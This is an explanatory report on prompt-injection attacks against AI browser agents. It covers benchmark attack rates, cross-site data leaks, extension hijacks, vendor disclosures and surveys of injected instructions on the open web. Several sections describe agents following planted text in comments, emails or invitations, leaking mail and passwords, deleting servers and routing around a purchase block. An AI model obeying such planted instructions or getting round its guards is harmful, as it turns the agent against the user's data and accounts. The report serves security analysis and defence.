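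A result of zero also needs careful interpretation. The Decoder reported Opus 5's score under a headline suggesting that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers, though the article noted that the zero depends on auto mode. With no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence, since a 2.3% rate would produce 129 scenarios without a success about one time in twenty (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). This calculation counts scenarios because successes cluster by scenario, so ten attempts at one scenario provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would lower the limit to 0.23%, overstating the certainty of the result.

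Even the 2.3% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. The calculation treats the 129 scenarios as a random sample of what an agent will meet, but Anthropic selected them by hand. Anthropic also made sure that the agent always saw the attack, which overstates the danger of an ordinary session. However, the test could not include attacks that criminals have yet to invent, and these could succeed more often.

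### What the browser test leaves out

According to the Fable 5.1 card, professional testers developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on later models without adapting them to each one. If the 129-scenario set had the same origin, as seems likely, this may account for part of the fall from 31.5% to 3.70%. Opus 4.8 is the direct successor of the model the testers targeted, while Opus 5 belongs to the next generation. An attacker who started from Opus 5 might find other weaknesses.

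Anthropic has another test that would help settle this. It has paid outside researchers to attack its latest models live, and earlier system cards include the results. The programme for Opus 5 was still being set up when Anthropic published that model's card.

The cards also give no browser result for Claude Cowork with injection scanning on and auto mode off, a setup that people use. Cowork, the desktop agent in which Anthropic ran the browser test, always scans incoming content for injections, but Anthropic switched this scanning off to measure the bare model and then measured auto mode. The risk for users without auto mode presumably lies somewhere between the two columns.

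Switching to an older model can also bring back old weaknesses. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes redirect requests from Fable 5.1 to another model, most often Opus 4.8 in this test. Opus 4.8 was handling the request in 20 of the 29 successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1, although it had taken over in only 11% of attempts. Attacks succeeded roughly 17% of the time when Opus 4.8 had taken over, compared with less than 1% when Fable 5.1 handled the whole attempt. The comparison is rough because attacks that trigger a classifier may be more dangerous to begin with. Still, a safeguard against one kind of misuse seems to have made another kind of attack easier. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and rated them all low in severity.

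### Computer-use tests and a corrected error

Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan that learns from its failures, to test agents that operate a whole screen. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 4.8 with thinking on and no added safeguards, it succeeded in 7.14% of attempts and in seven scenarios. The Fable 5.1 card reports five successes in 2,800 attempts against Opus 5, all in the same scenario, and two against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario. Fable 5.1 thus has the lower rate per attempt but the higher rate per scenario, though neither difference means much with so few successes.

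Some of the earlier computer-use results were wrong. Gray Swan discovered that its runs labelled "without thinking" had left thinking on for the Claude 5 models because the default setting had changed. Opus 5's published rate without thinking was 0.39%, with one scenario broken. The corrected figures are 3.57% and four scenarios. The original card made Opus 5 look equally safe with or without thinking, but thinking appears to provide much of its protection during computer use.

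However, thinking doesn't always help. In the 129-scenario browser test, Opus 4.8 did worse with thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). In a coding test from the same card, it did better with thinking (7.03%) than without it (17.44%). A developer who tested only one setting could draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

A low score can depend heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for coding agents, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, compared with 2.68% for the old version against the same model, Opus 5. The new version succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's scanning switched on, its success rate fell to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used for scoring, an opportunity real attackers don't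 have. Anthropic has not reported a similar upgrade for its computer-use or browser tests, so the low rates in those tests may be partly due to a weaker attacker.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 also covers prompt injection, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews that card section by section.

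### What other developers publish

No other large developer is known to report on its browser agent in this much detail. VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had disclosed around the time of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Anthropic had published success rates for between one and 200 attempts, and rates with and without safeguards. OpenAI and Google had published neither. On one measure, Google gave only relative improvements, which are hard to interpret without a starting point because a halved rate could mean a fall from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%.

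OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, describes controls carried over from Operator and new safeguards for the agent's command line and wider audience. When OpenAI launched the Atlas browser three months later, Willison complained that, on prompt injection, the announcement mostly referred readers to that card. OpenAI has since built an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in its agent. This may well make the product safer, but customers can't compare it with others unless OpenAI also publishes success rates.

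Meta has done more to develop shared tests than to publish figures on its own products. The WASP benchmark's first two authors, Evtimov and Zharmagambetov, work at Meta. The company also helped design the Gray Swan scenarios and entered SecAlign, a model its researchers had helped train to resist injections. The 16.5% figure for its Muse Spark model is public because Anthropic published it.

Microsoft's researchers have also studied other companies' agents. Jones and colleagues report an attack on OpenAI's Operator, not on Copilot. Neither Microsoft nor Perplexity had a model in the Gray Swan competition, so it produced no attack success rate for Copilot in Edge or for Comet. A score for the underlying model would not reflect either product's harness and safeguards.

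This uneven disclosure makes Anthropic's agents look riskier, relative to other developers' agents, than they may be. The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 is among the worst figures any developer has published about its own browser agent, and it is public only because Anthropic chose to test the model without its safeguards and publish the result. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses the same attacks on every company's models, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

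## Agents and the browser's separation of websites

Suppose someone has their bank's website open in one tab and a recipe site in another. Both sites run code in the same browser, which also holds the cookies that prove the user's identity to the bank. The same-origin policy prevents the recipe site's code from reading the balance, changing the bank's page or taking its cookies. The policy also covers frames, which are windows within a page that show content from another site, often an advertisement, so the page and the frame can't read each other.

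The same-origin policy restricts a page's code but lets a user copy a bank balance from one tab and paste it into another, because the user has presumably decided to do so. A browser agent reads and types with the user's access, but a sentence on a page can change what it does next. If it reads the bank's page and a recipe page during one task, the text of both goes into the same input to the model, which can then type part of one into the other. The browser doesn't block this because it can't distinguish it from ordinary typing.

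### What seven browsers let their agents do

Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how far agents cross this boundary. In late January and early February 2026, they built test websites and made the same requests in seven browsers. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with agent mode on and off.

| Browser and agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads what the user has typed | Types when the user asks | Cross-site theft |
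|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes, even passwords, in logged-in mode | Yes | Demonstrated |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, except passwords | Yes | Preconditions present |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, even passwords | Yes | Preconditions present |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes, except passwords | Preconditions present |
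| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary chat | No | Through chat memory | Yes, except passwords | Asks to switch to agent mode | Not reported |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | Not reported |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | Not reported |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | Not reported |

"Preconditions present" means that the agent could read another site's content and type into a page. An attacker would still need a working injection to use those abilities to steal data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner moved data between sites only in Atlas.

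Some of the differences come from how the products are built. Firefox's summary button sends the model the text of the main page but leaves out frames, so no injection can make the model reveal their contents. Claude for Chrome is an extension with permission to access every site, and it was the only agent that ran JavaScript on request, even inside frames from other sites. Copilot replied that it couldn't control pages, although Microsoft had begun a US preview of browser actions the previous October, so the version tested apparently lacked them.

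In other cases the researchers couldn't tell whether an agent was unable to do something or its model had refused. The difference matters for security because a better-written attack may overcome a refusal but can't extract data that the model never receives.

In Atlas, a page stole the content of a frame from another site, and a frame stole the content of the page around it. A malicious frame is the greater concern because many pages that people use while logged in carry advertisements in frames. A malicious page usually has less to steal, because most sites with private data refuse to appear in other sites' frames or don't recognise the user's login there.

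The researchers found no working injection in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome or Comet. When they told each agent to do what a test page instructed, it refused. But they made only simple attempts, since they were studying the browsers' design rather than the models' resistance. Notebookcheck reported that at the Black Hat conference later in 2026, the security company Zenity took over all three agents, along with Atlas and Copilot in Edge, using ordinary content such as emails and calendar invitations.

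An agent with these abilities could also let one site act on another, for example by submitting a form there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that Claude for Chrome could do this with JavaScript, though again they had no working prompt injection to trigger it.

Chat memory can carry false information between sites without any injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet sometimes used earlier conversations when answering questions about a new page. After the researchers visited a series of test pages about someone called Alice, Comet drew on several of them to list the animals she liked. A malicious page could have added a false entry to that list. In a more serious case, which the researchers described but didn't test, a user visits a fake bank site that gives a false phone number. The agent might recognise the site as fake but still repeat the number weeks later, when the user asks how to call the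 bank.

The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a complete prompt-injection attack, although the researchers call their Atlas test a full proof of concept. The disagreement may be about how much help the agent received, since the user in the study's basic injection test asked it to follow the page's instructions. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox had not replied when the paper appeared. The University of Washington project site, updated in April, lists Firefox as both having declined and not having replied.

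### Leaks with and without an attacker

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents carry private data between sites. In the main test, the user first asks the agent to handle private data on one site, such as a bank or pharmacy, and this data stays in the agent's history. The user then opens an imitation of X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms and asks for a routine task, such as posting a comment. An attacker has planted text on this second site to request the private data.

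A transfer between origins counts as a violation if the agent makes it without the user's authorisation. Copying an address to another site at the user's request would not count. Wang and colleagues scored the attacks more strictly, counting only runs in which the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so partial or reworded leaks did not count.

SOPBench tested the commercial browsers by hand, running each one three times on each of 50 pairs of sites. Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%), and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked it in 92 (61%). The University of Washington study had found only that Comet met the preconditions for theft. SOPBench demonstrates a cross-site leak in Comet, though the sites were imitations and the data leaked through the agent's history instead of a frame.

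The Comet result is surprising because Saban's attacks never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in longer browser tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues wrote their attacks to suit each page, for example as a note on how to handle a GitHub issue, and the agent was already preparing to write something there when it read them. Comet's harness may also have contributed.

Attacks also seem to have succeeded more often when the attacker controlled more of the page. With GPT-5.4 in BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, hand-written attacks succeeded in an average of 20% of runs on the imitation Reddit and 98% on Google Forms. An attacker can post only a comment or message on Reddit but writes the whole form on Google Forms, and a form is also a natural place to enter personal details. When software refined the attacks over repeated attempts, the Reddit average rose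 to 53.5%.

Wang and colleagues also report a violation rate of 100% without an attacker, in one unusual setup. They put a page with private data in a frame inside another site's page, then asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and type the summary into a box on it. The agent included the framed data every time, which is close to what the user had asked for. The researchers saw no violations when the agent visited the two sites one after the other with no planted text. The result shows that an innocent request can cause a leak, but not that agents often leak data in ordinary browsing.

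### Tracking where data came from

Wang and colleagues propose SOPGuard to prevent these leaks by applying the same-origin idea to the data an agent handles. Each time the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label for its origin. When the agent produces something new, SOPGuard prompts the model to list the stored items it used, then gives the result all of their labels. For example, an average of figures from a bank and a pharmacy is labeled with both origins.

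Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer. The average would trigger a warning even on the bank's site, because some of the data came from the pharmacy. Labeling every result with every site the agent had visited would be simpler, but it would cause false alarms whenever a task involved more than one site.

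With enforcement, BrowserOS took 2–6% longer to finish tasks in the tests, and its scores on three general benchmarks changed by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.53, however, so they are weak evidence of how enforcement would affect an agent that usually succeeds. SOPGuard also makes extra calls to the model, which raises the cost of running the agent.

SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to zero, both with and without an attacker. Transfers that the user approves don't count as violations, so this result shows that SOPGuard caught every transfer but doesn't show that a real user would have refused them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people overlooked browser warnings and became careless when they saw too many.

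SOPGuard also depends on the model to identify where text came from. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 did this well, with an average overlap of at least 0.955 out of 1 between their labels and the correct ones, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate. An attacker can also try to mislead the model about the labels. Wang and colleagues' attacks of this kind raised the violation rate only slightly, but they expect stronger ones may be possible.

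Detecting the planted text instead did not work well. Of the five detectors tested, WARD missed at most 2% of the malicious pages on any site but flagged 26–47% of the clean ones. BrowseSafe missed 41–64% of the malicious pages. Detection also cannot help when there is no planted text to find.

### Trail of Bits' stricter rule

Trail of Bits proposes a rule that doesn't rely on the AI model's judgement. The rule builds on the company's framework of four trust zones and the unsafe movements between them, which the company calls violations. The table lists the four kinds of violation by the company's names, with results from its tests. Trail of Bits did not name the products it tested, because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

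| Violation | What crosses between zones | Result in a test |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the conversation | The agent repeated false claims from a document |
| CTX_IN | Private data from the user's sites enters the conversation | Personalised search results gave away the user's location |
| REV_CTX_IN | Material from the conversation changes the user's browsing | The agent logged the user in to the attacker's account |
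| CTX_OUT | Material from the conversation reaches the wider internet | The agent sent details from the chat to an outside server |

Most of the attacks combined several violations. The location leak, for example, also needed an injection and an outgoing request.

Under the proposed rule, the browser keeps a list of the origins whose content has entered the conversation. While the list is empty, the agent can send requests anywhere. Once the list contains one origin, the agent can send requests only to that origin. Once it contains two or more, the agent can't send any requests. An agent that has read only the electricity supplier's site could therefore download an invoice from that site. If the agent had also read the user's email, it could no longer contact either site.

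This would stop the leaks in SOPBench without asking the user anything, but it would also prevent agents from doing tasks that involve several sites, such as comparing prices or forwarding an invoice to an accountant. SOPGuard allows such tasks with the user's approval. However, its published design checks text the agent types into a page, while Trail of Bits warns that almost any outgoing request can carry data, even one that opens an address.

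Neither approach separates users of the same site from each other. In one of Trail of Bits' tests, a direct message on Instagram caused the agent to collect names and message snippets from the recipient's account. If the agent can write in the Instagram chat, it can send this data to the attacker without leaving the site. The message and the private data have the same origin, so a rule based on origins allows the transfer.

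### Extensions and the links between an agent's parts

An agent consists of several parts that exchange messages. An attacker who can forge those messages can impersonate the user and issue commands, and so may not need to manipulate the model.

*Site Isolation is Dead*, a paper by Lee, Keum and colleagues from the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, examined this weakness in two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions. Modern browsers use site isolation, which runs each site in its own process, a separate running program, so that an attacker who takes over one site's process can't reach the others. An agent's main part runs in a protected process, where it receives the user's instructions and contacts the model. A helper script in each page's process sends the page's content to the main part.

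In eight of the nine products, an attacker who controlled a page's process could send the agent an instruction that it would carry out as if the user had typed it. The exception, WebPilot, only summarises pages and can't take risky actions. In all nine, the attacker could read data the agent had stored, such as chat histories, email addresses or API keys for paid access to a model. In one demonstration, Lee and colleagues had BrowserOS retrieve the abstract of a user's paper from a test copy of a conference submission site. In another, Nanobrowser sent a phishing email from the user's Gmail account, using the user's chat history to make it convincing.

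These attacks need a separate browser flaw that lets a page run its own code inside its process. Lee and colleagues used known flaws in an old version of Chromium. But researchers disclosed an average of at least one such flaw in Chrome every two months between January 2023 and December 2025, and Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers install security fixes late. In an ordinary browser, the attacker would need a second flaw to reach other sites, but an agent already has access to them.

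This weakness is easier to fix than prompt injection. The browser records which process sent each message, and a page can't forge that record. The agent's main part can therefore check the record and accept instructions only from the panel where the user types.

Malicious extensions can reach an agent without any flaw of this kind. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes BragJack, a set of attacks that the company Forever Security disclosed in September. In each product, the part of the agent inside the browser accepts commands from one of the vendor's web pages, which it trusts. Extensions are not supposed to control the browser, but many, including ad blockers, have permission to change web pages. Forever Security's extension could send commands to the agent by changing the trusted page.

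The extension could direct Claude in Chrome and the agents in Comet, Edge and Opera Neon, and in Comet it could also read files. In Chrome it couldn't direct Gemini, but it could read local files and switch on the camera and microphone. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the Chrome flaw separately and said an extension with basic permissions could have exploited it. Google fixed it in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed a less severe flaw in Edge in July. The other three findings rest on Forever Security's own account, though the company says all five vendors paid it rewards.

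All of these were demonstrations, and they work only if the user has already installed the malicious extension. Such an extension can do harm in any browser, since it can read and alter the pages the user visits. The agent gives it abilities that extensions normally lack, such as access to local files.

Links between products can extend an attack to the whole computer, or even to another one. *ThisBash Escape*, a November 2026 report by Weizman at Forever Security, describes a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature that sends work from a phone or browser to Anthropic's desktop agent. A browser extension that controlled the Claude website could make the desktop agent run code, even on a different machine signed in to the same account, such as the user's work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features have the same design.

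### Tools that websites offer to agents

WebMCP lets websites offer tools to agents. For example, a shop could provide product search as a tool, so the agent wouldn't have to find the search box and type into it. Like other structured calls, a call to such a tool is easier to check than a mouse click.

But the website provides the tool, so a malicious site can provide a misleading one. Montti (2026) reports in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* that Chrome warns in its WebMCP guidance of agents being manipulated through the tools they are built to trust. This risk is similar to that of the malicious skill files in Saban's tests, since agents also take instructions from tool descriptions.

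Tools could also carry data between sites. If an agent reads the user's bank page and then calls a tool on another site, the tool's inputs can contain bank details, just as a typed comment can. A system that checks only what the agent types into a page would miss them, so it would have to check tool calls too.

### Seeing less or doing more

In the University of Washington tests, the browsers with the safest designs were also the least useful. Firefox's agent could summarise a page but could not fill in a form on it. The four agents that could read frames and type into pages could do much more of what a person can, but they were also the only ones for which the researchers demonstrated cross-site theft or found its preconditions. WebPilot was safe from forged instructions because it could do little with them.

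A product's place in this comparison can change quickly. Copilot in Edge couldn't act on pages in the February tests, but in September Forever Security reported that an extension could make it act on them.

Trail of Bits suggests running the agent in a separate browser that has none of the user's logins, much as Operator did, although the user must then log in again for some tasks. Google instead keeps the user's logins available and limits Chrome's agent to sites related to the task. This is more convenient, but the protection depends on how reliably the browser identifies those sites.

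Browser developers faced a similar trade-off when they moved frames from different sites into separate processes. They had to rebuild the find-in-page feature so that it could search every frame without leaking data between them. Agents are harder to redesign because a user can ask them for almost anything. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest using separate agents for each origin, recording where information came from, and reserving sensitive actions for people. Their paper recommends that people avoid agentic browsers for now, while their project site only advises caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome because it can run JavaScript on any page.

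## Flaws found in released products and attacks seen on the open web

Reports often confuse three kinds of evidence about released agents. The first is a demonstration, in which a researcher hijacks a product under conditions the researcher chose. The second is hostile instructions on a public website, which show that somebody is trying to influence AI systems, whether or not any system obeys. The third is confirmed harm, meaning a real user lost money, data or control of an account. By late 2026 researchers had published many demonstrations and found thousands of pages with instructions for AI systems, but none of the disclosures and web surveys described below documents a confirmed victim.

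The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has recorded demonstrations as actual harm, so counting such entries as victims would give the wrong number. *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry, says that flaws researchers had presented at a conference were "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property". *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026) calls the harm "direct and realized in the proof-of-concept", although the stolen login details came from a file in a controlled test.

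### Attacks through comments, emails and invitations

In the most worrying demonstrations, the attacker only has to post a comment or send a message. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib describe one from August 2025 in *Agentic Browser Security*. They work for Brave, whose browser competes with Perplexity's Comet. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. The agent looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for their Perplexity account, read the code in their open Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the account.

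OpenAI's Atlas browser faced similar tests as soon as it came out that October. Fortune (2025) reports that several researchers manipulated its agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link. eWeek's *ChatGPT Atlas Vulnerability Turns AI Browser Into Weapon* (2025) describes a different flaw, found by the browser-security company LayerX, that let an attacker slip commands into ChatGPT's memory, where they could affect later sessions. OpenAI's security chief publicly called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

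Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, announced a family of flaws called PleaseFix on 3 March 2026. In the main demonstration, described in Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, the attacker sent a calendar invitation and the user asked Comet to accept it. The agent then visited the attacker's website, read files on the user's computer and sent them out, while appearing to accept the invitation normally. If the user's password manager, 1Password, was unlocked, the same method could give the attacker every stored password and lock the user out.

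At the Black Hat conference in August, Zenity extended PleaseFix to the agents in Chrome, Edge and Atlas and to Claude in Chrome. Against Claude, the attacker needed one email and a user who asked for an inbox summary. The agent leaked the user's Gmail, shared their entire Google Drive and helped the attacker take over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting.

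To attack OpenAI's Atlas browser, the attacker posted a comment under a popular post on X. SecurityWeek gives the example of a user who asks Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post. The comment diverted the agent to WhatsApp, where it sent phishing messages to all the user's contacts. In a second test, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had blocked the agent from pressing the final purchase button, so the agent asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* nevertheless calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser its researchers had tested, partly because it could not open local files and asked users to confirm sensitive actions.

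Some of the August attacks went beyond websites. Comet and Gemini in Chrome gave the attacker a command line on the user's computer through developer tools already running there, and Copilot in Edge corrupted a database. Another method planted false entries in the browser's history, which agents later treated as facts about the user. As a result, Gemini deleted live servers from a cloud account, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private code repository. The false entries remain until the user clears the history, so an attack could take effect long after the user leaves the page that planted them.

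Zenity markets these as "0Click" attacks. The user usually doesn't have to click on anything from the attacker, but does have to ask the agent for something, such as an inbox summary. Planting a false history entry takes one click, by either the user or the agent. Zenity's demonstrations show what could happen in five products, but it gives no success rates, so the benchmark tests are better evidence of how often it would happen.

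### Attacks that need a visit to a hostile page

Other demonstrations require the user to take the agent to a page the attacker controls. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, October 2025) describes two. In Comet, the user took a screenshot of a page and asked about it, and the agent followed instructions in text too faint for a person to notice. In Fellou, a smaller agentic browser, the instructions were visible. The user only had to ask the agent to open the page, because Fellou sent the page's content to its model even when the user hadn't asked for a summary.

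In LayerX's BioShocking attack, published in June 2026, the user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on the attacker's page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, and its last step is to open a code repository the user can access and copy out login details. LayerX reports that all six tools it tested did so: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Claude in Chrome.

The result suggests that an agent's refusal to steal passwords can depend on whether it treats the request as real. However, LayerX doesn't give the number of attempts or name the models behind the tools. It reported the flaw to five of the vendors in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026, five to eight months before publication, so the six successes may apply to older versions of products that change every few weeks.

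### Attacks from another extension

A third group of flaws has little to do with persuading a model. Claude in Chrome takes commands from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, and researchers found three ways to send it commands the user had not given.

In March 2026, researchers disclosed ShadowPrompt, a flaw that let any website send a prompt to the Claude in Chrome extension as though the user had typed it. According to Borah's *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (2026), it combined two ordinary programming mistakes, one in another company's software on an Anthropic web address. Anthropic fixed the flaw. In May, LayerX disclosed ClaudeBleed, which let another browser extension do much the same, even without special permissions. Anthropic replied that it already knew of the flaw and would fix it in the next version. The new version limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, but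 LayerX called this a partial fix.

In July, Manifold Security showed that an extension able to run code on claude.ai could still forge a click and start one of the nine tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, calendar and most recent Google document. By default, the user had to approve the task, but if the user had switched on "Act without asking", it ran with no prompt. Manifold demonstrated that the forged click worked, but did not show an attacker obtaining the user's mail. It also reported a second weakness that could remove the approval step, but only if an attacker could reach it through another flaw.

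*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups Manifold's work with three other attacks on AI agents that appeared within about ten days that month, including one that used poisoned memory. The danger to ordinary users of Claude in Chrome was narrower than Manifold suggests, because the attacker first needed a malicious extension in the user's browser, as in the BragJack attacks.

### How vendors responded

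The table sets out the main disclosures. The replies are mostly the researchers' accounts of what vendors told them.

| Product and date | What the attacker controlled | Outcome | Vendor's reply and state of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, August 2025 | A Reddit comment | Takeover of the user's Perplexity account | Perplexity issued fixes; Brave found them incomplete |
| Comet and Fellou, October 2025 | Text on a web page | Misuse of the agent's browser tools | Brave reported no reply or fix |
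| Atlas, October 2025 | Text in a document or link | Changes to the agent's behaviour | OpenAI called the general problem unsolved |
| Comet, March 2026 | A calendar invitation and a website | Theft of local files and passwords | Perplexity blocked file access; Zenity got round the block twice |
| Claude in Chrome, May 2026 | Another extension | Commands of the attacker's choice | Anthropic issued a partial fix |
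| Six tools, June 2026 | A web page | Login details copied from a test repository | OpenAI fixed it; Anthropic's patch failed; Perplexity closed the report; three vendors did not reply |
| Claude in Chrome, July 2026 | Another extension with access to claude.ai | Tasks that read mail, documents and calendar | Anthropic closed the reports; no fix by 14 July |
| Atlas, August 2026 | A comment on X | Phishing messages and an Amazon order | OpenAI acknowledged the report in January; Atlas closed on 9 August |
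| Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | An email | Leaked mail and takeover of several accounts | Zenity reported it to Anthropic but lists no fix |

Fixes often blocked one route and left others open, and attackers can keep looking for new ones as long as the agent itself follows a stranger's instructions. Perplexity responded to Brave's first report within two days, but Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. By 13 August 2025 the attack seemed to have stopped working, and Brave published its account a week later. Further tests then showed that Comet was still vulnerable. In 2026, Zenity twice found another way to reach local files that Perplexity had just put off limits.

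Flaws in an extension's code should be easier to fix, because a programmer can specify exactly which commands to accept, so the delay over Manifold's findings is harder to excuse. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Manifold told Anthropic about both weaknesses on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report on forged clicks because the underlying problem was already covered by the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It closed the other because only the extension could trigger the behaviour, a point Manifold accepts for now. Yet Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June, and the vulnerable code was unchanged in the version current in July. In September, Borah wrote that the ClaudeBleed bug was closed, but named no version later than the partial fix.

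Some vendors also disagree with researchers about what counts as a flaw. CTech reports that after the Black Hat presentation some of the five companies had fixed the problems, while others described the behaviour as intended. Both positions can be sincere, because an agent that reads email and then acts on a website is working as advertised, but it does harm when it follows an attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

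### How far to trust the disclosures

Almost everyone who published these demonstrations had a commercial interest in the subject. Zenity and LayerX sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Akamai, a large internet-services company, has bought LayerX. Brave was developing its own browser agent when it criticised Comet. Borah works for Akto, another security vendor. These companies gain from alarming descriptions and have no reason to publish attacks that failed, so a buyer can't learn from the disclosures how often an agent resists attack.

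Although the companies reporting these flaws have a commercial motive, several of their findings have support from elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's report, and Anthropic told LayerX that it already knew about ClaudeBleed. Manifold's finding is the best checked, because reporters at The Hacker News unpacked the extension and found both weaknesses in the code. The BioShocking table has less support, because LayerX is the only source for its claims that OpenAI fixed the flaw, Anthropic's patch failed and three smaller vendors did not respond.

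The researchers sometimes credit vendors too. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Kaul Sahib writes that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas. This is a flattering claim for Brave to make, but Zenity found confirmation steps in Atlas of the kind Brave had recommended.

### Instructions for AI systems on public websites

Researchers have searched the web to learn whether anyone uses prompt injection outside a laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* gives the most detailed count. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles on the subject. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other databases brought the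 total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

Few of the injections found on the open web resemble the attacks in the demonstrations. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts, the route that Brave and Zenity used against Comet and Atlas.

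The aims were mostly disruptive or defensive, as the next table shows. It covers all 15,387 injections, and some have more than one aim.

| Aim | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | Produce meaningless output |
| Protection of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | Do not reuse or train on the page |
| Detection of bots | 3,096 | Give a reply that reveals an AI system |
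| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task for another |
| Promotion | 1,521 | Recommend a product or praise a job candidate |
| Data theft | 13 | Reveal secrets or the developer's instructions |

Most of these injections seem to have been written by website owners who dislike scrapers, and very few appear to come from people trying to steal from users of browser agents. Only four of the 13 injections aimed at data theft were designed to steal secrets other than the developer's instructions. However, the disruptive group includes 157 attempts to make a system run commands, some of which would delete files or databases if they worked.

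About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends along with a page. An agent working from screenshots or the page's elements would not normally receive these headers, but a scraper might. This also suggests that scrapers were the intended target. The injections tend to stay in place. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

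The researchers also tested whether the planted instructions work by asking 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models did worst, following them in 8% of runs when given plain text without the page's markup. Commercial models followed them in 0.6% of runs. The overall rate was low partly because some models failed to produce a usable summary when the page was too long. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. None of the models could click or use an account, so the experiment measures how well these instructions work on a summariser and is only weak evidence about a logged-in agent.

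Google found a similar mix in its own search of Common Crawl, published in April 2026. It included pranks, attempts to promote businesses, notes meant to improve AI summaries and efforts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure them to a page that never finished loading. Google saw only a few attempts at theft, and these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Criminals had apparently not yet adopted the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

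Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it didn't give the number of pages, so the increase could be from a very small base. Other security companies found hostile text on live sites that spring. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes examples seen by Palo Alto Networks, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports on findings by Forcepoint, which included both harmless and malicious instructions.

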